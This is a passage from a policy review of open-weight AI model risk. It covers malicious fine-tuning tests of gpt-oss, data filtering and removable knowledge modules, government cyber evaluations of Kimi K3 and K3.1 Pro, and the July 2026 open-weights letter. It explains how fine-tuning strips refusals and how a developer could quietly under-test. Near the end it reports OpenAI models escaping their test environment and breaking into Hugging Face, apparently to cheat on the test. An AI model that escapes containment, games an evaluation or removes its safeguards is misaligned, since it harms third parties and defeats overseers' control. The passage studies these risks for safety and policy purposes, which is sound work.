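The review improved the tests, but it wasn't an independent check on the decision to publish the weights. METR (2025) explains that OpenAI limited the recommendations to ones it could carry out within 14 business days, and that METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its public account of the review. OpenAI used this power to have METR remove a comparison with an earlier draft of the paper, although METR says its conclusions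 stayed the same.

More seriously, OpenAI never published the scores that would have counted as High. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement. When pressed again, it said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or the reasons for them.

This matters because o3, the model used for comparison, was itself close to the threshold. It had already beaten the expert scores on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. One suggestion from reviewers was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI reasonably kept it, since it measured something the other tests missed. But a judgement that relies this heavily on one kind of test needs a public pass mark. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether gpt-oss passed comfortably or narrowly.

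In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel similarly argue that OpenAI measured its model against a standard that keeps changing, by internal rules and without external oversight. The claim about oversight is a little unfair to the outside reviewers, though none of them could have stopped the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests.

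### What the tests could miss

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the most dangerous version of gpt-oss. Their training data was small and had gaps, for instance no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They might also have made the model more capable by training it further on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

OpenAI tested the model with a browser and a command line. Other researchers had already gotten better results with systems that keep track of progress and split a task among several copies of a model. The weights of gpt-oss are fixed, but people can keep connecting them to better software, so a score from August 2025 is a lower bound on what the model can do.

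Later training methods raise the same difficulty. OpenAI could repeat the tests when somebody discovers a better technique, but the result would come too late for the copies already in use. By March 2026 people were downloading the larger model more than three million times a month.

The choice of attacker also left out malicious users who lack the money or skill to retrain the model themselves but could download a version that someone else has improved. METR notes that its review did not cover a biotechnology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the result. A well-funded attacker could also share a retrained model.

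A developer also has an interest in passing its own test. There is no evidence that OpenAI held back effort, and it used its best training methods. But a team that wants to publish a model can stop testing a little early, and outsiders cannot easily tell. The remedy is to give independent testers full access to the weights and enough time to try to make the model dangerous.

### Filtering the training data

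If attackers can remove a model's refusals, the remaining option for a built-in safeguard is to train a model that never learns the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach more thoroughly than any earlier public work. The researchers, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights.

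The researchers trained one model on ordinary data and the others on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. The filter searched each document for technical terms from a list and sent those with at least two to a small AI classifier, which separated worrying texts from ordinary biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search had caught, about 8% of the main training data.

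They then measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology related to threats but harmless in itself. The questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model couldn't compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no decline.

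The researchers then ran a more important test, which was whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge. They trained the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, in 10,000 rounds of adjustment. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. They were also unaffected by fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid the other models' safeguards. This is valuable in itself, because most people who fine-tune a model don't want to make it dangerous.

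O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 rounds is not many, since the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. They expect the shortage of good data to be a bigger obstacle, because the biology texts and questions they used came from a project that had cost over $200,000. But OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars. Filtering may be enough to stop a lone novice, but it only adds expense and delay for an attacker with that much money.

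Filtering failed when the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer, which the filtered models could use about as well as the ordinary one. Adding a second safeguard, called circuit breaking, prevented this. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's processing of harmful material. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

How much this matters is disputed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model adds little, because a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves. But a novice may not know what to search for or how to apply what they find, and a knowledgeable model could help with both. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that no one had tested whether large models that lack knowledge of a subject are also worse at researching it.

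Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for general behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised scores on the threat questions.

### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

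OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data too. It reused a filter from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and roughly halved the material from several biology sources. To see whether the halving had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. Once neither model refused requests any longer, the two did about equally well on biology.

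The two results are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on the subject, whereas a model trained on half of the texts will still be exposed to most of the facts. Their models were also far smaller and weaker than gpt-oss, and a more capable model may need less material to learn the same thing. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which explanation is right, because the company hasn't published how much its filter removed or how many dangerous texts it missed.

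Other developers are no more open about their training data. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies "are incredibly secretive" about it, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright. A regulator therefore learns very little from a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data.

### Removable modules

Another drawback of filtering is that it takes knowledge away from everyone. A vaccine researcher needs the virology that a developer would want to keep from a terrorist, and training separate frontier models with and without it would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way round this problem. The company AE Studio did the research in collaboration with Anthropic.

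They add a small group of extra artificial neurons, called a module, to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology texts, it can draw on everything it knows, but the training mainly changes the virology module, so knowledge of virology collects there instead of spreading through the whole model. The developer can later delete the module or leave it in for trusted users. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

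The researchers made separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code in a model with 800 million weights. Deleting a module removed the ability almost as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and had little effect on the model's other abilities. Deletion also withstood malicious fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. A method that tried to erase the knowledge after training only hid it, and fine-tuning brought nearly all of it back.

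The method may cope better than filtering with poorly labelled data. When the researchers removed the subject labels from half the training texts, filtering let much of the unlabelled material through, while the modules still absorbed a good part of it. This could be an advantage, since nobody has accurate labels for trillions of words.

A developer of open models could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights, and offer the complete model to vetted customers on its own servers. In July 2026, Anthropic named the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But the largest model in the experiments had 5 billion weights, compared with 117 billion for gpt-oss-120b. Deletion set larger models back further relative to complete models of the same size, but even after deletion, the larger models had more knowledge of the deleted subject than the smaller ones did.

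The researchers measured how well a model predicts text, not how much it would help an attacker. They have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products and may never do so, according to its paper *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Some dangerous abilities, perhaps including hacking, may be too closely tied to useful ones for any method to separate them.

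### Problems that remain open

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which Casper and 21 others published in March 2026, lists 16 unsolved problems, several of which concern safeguards added after the main training. Outside testers could usually undo the best of these safeguards within several hundred rounds of fine-tuning, and the methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. It isn't yet clear that any amount of resistance to fine-tuning would be a serious obstacle, since thousands of rounds may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

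There is also no standard set of attacks for testers to try, and trying every variation would cost too much. Most research looks at fine-tuning, but people can also make a model less safe by merging it with another, compressing it or cutting parts out. Casper and his co-authors knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with malicious fine-tuning before release.

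Others on the list would let the developer keep some control for a while. A developer could publish most of a model and keep the last part on its own servers, but nobody knows how easily attackers could rebuild a missing part of a large model, and every answer would require sending data back and forth between the user and those servers. Developers could also encrypt a model so that it runs only with their help, but this works only for models with tens of millions of weights, and large models have thousands of times more. Researchers are also looking for ways to mark weights permanently, so that investigators could trace a harmful model to its source.

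### What a rule could require now

The tests on gpt-oss were new in 2025, and a regulator can now treat the basic idea as established. Thinking Machines has since done part of the same for Inkling. DeepSeek has tested a model without its service-level safeguards, which is a weaker check because an attacker can do more than switch off a filter. For the most capable open-weight models, a rule could reasonably demand that the developer:

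- test versions without refusals and with extra training in each dangerous field, using good current tools, and state what budget and skill it assumed;
- set the scores that would count as too dangerous before testing begins, and give them to the regulator even if it keeps them from the public;
- compare the model with a fixed baseline, such as web search alone, as well as with the latest open models;
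- give outside testers the weights, and let them report to the regulator without the developer's approval;
- disclose how much training data it removed and how it checked the filter.

None of this requires a scientific advance. The cost would be modest for a company that trains frontier models but could be too high for a university, which is a good reason to exempt weaker models. The fixed baseline would show the cumulative effect of many small releases, which Wallace and colleagues also want developers to consider.

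No developer yet knows how to build a frontier model that nobody can make dangerous, so a rule requiring one would amount to a ban on publishing the most capable weights. A government might want such a ban, but it should say so openly and not present it as a technical standard. Rules also should not require filtering or removable modules by name, because OpenAI's version of filtering achieved little. It would be better to test whether the dangerous knowledge is missing and how much effort it takes to put it back.

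It is harder to decide what should happen when a model fails. OpenAI did not have to make that decision for gpt-oss, though its researchers expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. Özcan and colleagues suggest releasing models in tiers, with stricter conditions as capabilities increase. Their later article adds that some weights might go only to verified users, but Meta's experience with LLaMA suggests that such limits don't hold for long. A more dependable option is to offer hosted access while defenders prepare, then publish the weights if new tests support it.

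## Kimi K3, a near-frontier model that anyone can download

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its apps and API, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It published them on that date, according to Anzen Research, which later audited the model. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reported that K3 finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, two of the strongest closed models at the time, on many benchmarks. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost four times as many as GLM-5.3, so few people own hardware that can run it. Its release also prompted an industry letter defending open models.

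The licence lets people use, change and pass on the model. According to TechInformed, some companies that sell access to K3 as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot, but companies that only use it internally do not. Moonshot therefore keeps some influence over hosting companies.

Most AI policy assumes that a few companies run the strongest models and can filter requests or check customers. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark argues that this assumption fails once a model like K3 is published. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with K3's developer, Moonshot, but he also expects open models to bring large benefits, including a boom in new businesses. He suspected that K3 was less capable than its scores implied, because Moonshot might have tuned it for popular benchmarks. Government tests of its hacking ability gave his suspicion some support.

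### The joint British and American tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. It compares K3 with the most capable American models and with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which in June had been the best open-weight model at hacking.

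The agencies used two tests. Carnegie Mellon University developed one of them, ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 41 tasks involve recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A model gets credit for partial progress, and the most serious result is full control of the target.

The other test, "The Last Ones", measures whether a model can carry out a long attack without help. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and its 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

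| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks that ended in full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps reached in the simulated attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

By average number of steps completed, K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and far behind the American models. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six and seven out of ten. No model had completed the attack before Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). An open-weight model therefore did it about three months after the first closed one, though less reliably.

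One success in ten attempts is a rough measurement, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, someone who made 22 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, the early failures might alert the owner.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own, provided someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no defenders, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and the designers had made sure a route through the network existed.

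### Safeguards and the limits of the comparison

K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop attacks and break into the simulated network when the agencies asked it to. Publishing the weights therefore removed no effective safeguard against hacking, but it ended Moonshot's chance to add one on its servers.

The agencies switched off the American models' service-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. The public versions have these safeguards on, so the gap in what an ordinary attacker could obtain was smaller than the gap in ability shown in the table. A hacker who can't get past an American company's filters may get more help from a weaker model that never refuses.

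The agencies could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models, which drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The agencies also had no power over the release. For a full assessment to affect a release decision, a government would need access well before the planned date, and Moonshot left only 11 days between offering K3 as a service and publishing it.

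It isn't clear why K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general benchmarks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have had few examples of hacking to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on an accusation and on a guess about what the copied answers contained.

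The security company Irregular later tested K3 on a copy it ran itself. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model had plenty of technical knowledge, and attributed its remaining disadvantage mainly to unreliability over long tasks. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. K3 solved none of Irregular's hardest set of tasks, which involve finding unknown flaws in real software.

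### How far open models trail closed ones

UK AISI measured the general gap between open and closed models in July 2026, before it could include K3. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in the institute's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

To calculate the lag, the institute gave open and closed models the same tests, matched each open model with a closed one that performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates. It used 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus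 4.5, which had come out five months earlier.

On the long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which put it almost seven months behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking. The four-to-seven-month gap therefore applies to the best open model, and V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks.

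Small weaknesses add up over many steps, which is one likely reason the lag is longer on long tasks. If a model had a 98% chance of completing each of 32 steps, it would finish all of them 52% of the time. At 95% per step, it would finish 19% of the time. Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, but the example shows how two models that look similar on short tasks can differ greatly on long ones. UK AISI could not tell whether the open models had stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they were bad at sustaining a plan. It also treated the longer lag as weaker evidence, because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

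A lag in months can be misleading in other ways. It measures how long open models take to catch up, but it is a poor measure of how much weaker they are in the meantime. When closed models improve suddenly, as they did in April 2026, being four months behind can mean being much weaker. The lag also depends on when it is measured. The day before GLM-5.2 came out, the best open model in the study was level with a closed model nearly seven months old. A day later, the lag was four months.

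The institute thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again.

The open models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, the average costs were:

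| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model of similar ability | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

A full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude. The extra attempts would help if success depended partly on chance, but not if the model always got stuck at the same point. Low prices also make it practical for defenders to check large amounts of old code that nobody would pay an expert to read.

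### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July UK AISI could not say whether open models would repeat the jump in ability that closed models had made in April. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, largely settled the question. Moonshot released it as a service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights in November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training, including practice in hundreds of fields.

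This time Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability. It removed material related to hacking from the training data and the practice tasks, while keeping general programming. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. Moonshot then compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

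| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the restrictions | 90.5% |

The restrictions doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The remaining improvement presumably came from getting better at programming and at long tasks in general, which is what Moonshot's customers want. This supports the suspicion that removing data works less well for hacking than for biology. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so the restrictions probably couldn't remove what K3 had already learned about hacking.

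Moonshot's comparison with DeepSeek illustrates the problem with marginal risk. K3.1 Pro scored lower than an existing open model, so by that standard it added little risk. Comparing it with K3 instead would have shown an increase of almost 48 percentage points in three months.

In December, UK AISI tested the new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three simulated networks with better security than the earlier network. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), UK AISI calls it the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that the smallest network followed basic security guidance and had antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro broke into it completely in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1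 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These differences are too small to show that either model is better.

K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, although the testers had not modified it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that each successful attack cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and those cost as much as successful ones, each success on the smallest network would cost about $140, which is still very little compared with an expert's wages.

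The networks again had no human defenders, and UK AISI warned that the results don't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network. Neither model got through the hardest of the three networks, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had, so closed models were still ahead.

The institute concluded that open models had become more capable while the lag had stayed about the same. K3.1 Pro became publicly available as a service about four months after Mythos 5, and as downloadable weights about five months after.

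In July, the agencies assessed K3 as Moonshot had released it and found it well behind the frontier. Three months later, Moonshot had trained the same model further, and it matched Mythos 5. This took a great deal of computing power and expertise, so most people who downloaded K3 could not have done the same, but a government or a large company might have. A test before release should therefore include some attempt to improve the model, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did.

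### What defenders can do with the months

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5, and in June the American government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using it. By November anyone could download a model that performed about as well on UK AISI's tests. On this evidence, the restrictions kept that level of hacking ability away from the public for about five months.

Restricting a hosted model therefore delays attacks by months, as long as the lag holds. UK AISI calls this delay preparation time for defenders, and its value depends on how much they get done. If nobody used the stronger model to look for flaws, a restriction would delay the same attacks by five months and deprive legitimate users of access for just as long.

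A small change in the lag can greatly change how long organisations have to install repairs. Suppose defenders need one month to find the flaws a new model can exploit and two more to write and test the repairs. A lag of seven months then leaves four months for installation, while a lag of four months leaves only one. The time for installation falls by three-quarters, although the lag falls by less than half.

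Installing fixes is probably the hardest part to speed up. AI can help find flaws and write fixes, but a hospital or a water company still has to take systems offline and check that everything works afterwards. Some old equipment no longer gets software fixes, and extra months do little for its owners unless they replace it or disconnect it from the network. Moonshot argues that open-weight models are especially useful for older software that receives little attention, because they let more organisations inspect it. Moonshot is right that this gives more organisations access to the tools, but they can only act on the flaws they find if somebody can fix the software.

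One company's restriction can also lose its effect before open models catch up. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. Within weeks, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good, completing "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos. GPT-5.5 was a hosted model, so OpenAI could still block some misuse, but the full head start depends on every frontier company maintaining effective safeguards.

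Governments have more influence over the start of this period than over its end. They can't order Moonshot to wait, and the American framework for reviewing new models leaves out open ones. Governments can arrange for defenders to get access to a closed model before its public release, which gives them more time to prepare without delaying that release. They can also pay for repairs to widely used software and set deadlines for operators of essential services to install them. Closed developers might lengthen the lag itself if they can make distillation harder, though K3.1 Pro's rapid improvement suggests that any effect could be short.

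All these measurements concern hacking, and UK AISI warns against applying them to other abilities. The same number of months would probably help defenders less against biological weapons, because developing a vaccine or building a system to detect outbreaks usually takes much longer than repairing a program. For hacking, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the closed frontier of late 2026 at some point in 2027.

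## The open letter of July 2026 and whether openness reduces misuse

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration considered banning or limiting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, twenty-five companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restricting open weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July. Both sides opposed a ban but disagreed about whether making capable models widely available helps defenders more than attackers.

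### The letter

Much of the letter concerns business. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, increase competition, and let customers keep control of their data. They also make three claims about security:

- Defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use, so that they can detect, simulate and respond to attacks.
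- If anyone can examine a model, more people will find its faults and develop safeguards for it, as happened with open-source software.
- Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because these models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders don't notice.

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still think prohibition is the wrong response. They want the government to widen access to computing power and invest in shared data and testing tools. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, though they accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models.

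### Who signed, and what they sell

The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which mostly sell access to closed models, were not among them. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* (2026). OpenAI's signature was a surprise because, two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. They included Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026), but not Anthropic.

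A company's source of revenue helps predict its position, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, and Lü (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describe several of the interests involved:

| Company | Signed? | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At launch | Sells the chips that run open models, and plans to spend $26 billion on such models over five years |
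| Microsoft | At launch | Rents out computing power for open models, and is OpenAI's largest shareholder |
| Replit, a coding service | At launch | Builds on other companies' models, so it gains from cheap ones |
| OpenAI | Late | Sells hosted access, but may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer |
| Anthropic | No | Sells hosted access, and accuses Chinese developers of copying its models |

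OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheap open models could reduce their profits. These commercial interests don't show which side is right, because Nvidia would want open models to spread and Anthropic would lose business to them regardless of whether the models helped defenders or were dangerous.

Critics also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June, the American government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It objected to the order because other companies' models had the same capability. The Next Web points out that the letter's signatories were now making much the same argument, that a restriction mainly takes a capability away from people who follow the rules. But Anthropic wanted to keep selling access it could withdraw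 later, which is different from publishing weights.

### Amodei's reply

In his post on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. That danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, since the worst model might be one it trains in secret for its army.

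He also fears misuse, and thinks open weights may carry a higher risk of it because developers can't monitor their use or withdraw them. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

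Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, and wanted to settle the question by testing models before release.

Such tests can settle only part of the question because they measure what a model can do, not how quickly hospitals will install software patches or how many attackers have no other model to use. Commey (2026) therefore argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that two equally capable models may call for different release decisions.

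### Objections to mandatory tests

Techdirt (2026), a technology-policy blog, objected that mandatory tests can become box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. It also argued that acting against distillation adds nothing to safety, because a test would catch a dangerous ability however the model acquired it.

The point about cost is good, although exempting weaker models would answer much of it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), calls the exemption the right structure but doesn't want AI companies to set the threshold by themselves. Techdirt's argument about distillation is weaker, because an American test would not bind a developer in China. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to work and would need the Chinese government's agreement. Without that agreement, making distillation harder might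 at least slow developers who face no test.

Neither critic mentions that an equal test could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models. A company that offers hosted access could pass by showing that its filters block dangerous requests, whereas a developer of open weights would have to show that the model itself lacks the dangerous ability. Supporters of an equal test should acknowledge that it could have this effect.

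### Examining a model and using it to examine software

The signatories' comparison with open-source software combines two claims. One is that outsiders can find and fix faults in an open model itself. The other is that defenders can use an open model to find faults in other software.

Open weights let outsiders study a model by retraining it and measuring what happens inside it, and publish their methods. Much of the research on durable safeguards depends on this. But outsiders can't read weights as a programmer reads source code, so they mostly find faults by testing the model. Even in readable code, a fault can go unnoticed despite many potential examiners. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview found bugs that had survived for years in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, two well-known open-source projects (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, 2026).

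Finding a flaw in a model also helps less than finding one in software. When someone fixes a flaw in a web browser, nearly all users want the fix, because the flaw exposes them to attack. If the flaw is that a model will help plan an attack, the users most likely to misuse the model want to keep the flaw, and they can do so if they have downloaded the weights.

The claim about examining other software is stronger. A company can run an open model on its own confidential code, and the model's developer can't cut off the company's access. In July 2026 the network company Cisco released small open-weight models called Antares that search for bugs on a customer's own machines. Cisco claimed that they beat much larger closed models at this task (Constantin, 2026, *Cisco’s tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini*).

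These searches now take very little skill. Otto (2026), who had no coding experience, describes in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how he used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites used. Otto reported it, but a criminal could have done the same search and kept the flaw secret.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

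The best-documented case of an open model helping defenders came a week before the letter. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face's servers through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between several internal systems over a weekend. The company wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried hosted frontier models, which Fortune (2026) later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

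Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that analysis with AI took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model in-house kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company. The company advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

This is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct defenders, although Hugging Face has an interest in open models and signed the letter. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which announced a group to promote open security tools, credited GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the intrusion, but Hugging Face's disclosure credits it only with the analysis. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could solve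 much of the problem by vetting security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them. Mishcon de Reya similarly recommends tiered access with real accountability, but adds that some work requires a local model because the data can't be sent off-site.

The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. According to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem. The incident supports the signatories' claim that closed models can fail in dangerous ways. But it is weak evidence on whether to publish weights, since OpenAI used the main model involved only internally, and publishing it would not have prevented the attack.

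Anthropic's shutdown in June is a clearer example of a single point of failure. One government order took two leading models away from every customer for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. About 100 security experts signed a letter asking the government to reverse it, partly because defenders had lost their best tools. Nobody could have switched off downloaded weights this way. But open weights can still create a shared weakness, because thousands of companies may run copies of one model with the same undiscovered fault, and each must replace its own copy.

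### Who gains most from a release

The signatories are right that defenders need capable models, but a release also reaches attackers. Commey's mathematical model compares how much a release helps each group. If a developer withholds its weights, well-resourced attackers may steal them, copy the model by distillation or find a foreign equivalent. Ordinary defenders may take longer to find a substitute, because they have less money and usually obey the law. Withholding could then delay defenders more than the well-resourced attackers it was meant to stop.

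Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). In the starting case, λ is 0.95 for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for defenders. Commey also considers opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get and have almost no chance of finding a substitute. After one year, this gives:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute without a release | What a release adds |
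|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0% | Nearly 100 percentage points |

In this example, a release helps defenders more than spies, as the signatories would expect, but it helps opportunistic attackers most of all. The overall effect depends on how many opportunistic attackers there are, how much harm each can do and how well defenders use their new tools. Commey compared four policies, ranging from controlled access to releasing weights with minimal restrictions, and each came out best under some assumptions.

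The rates are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. They may also be too slow for hacking, since an open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on British tests about five months after its release. If everyone soon finds a substitute, withholding has less effect on all three groups.

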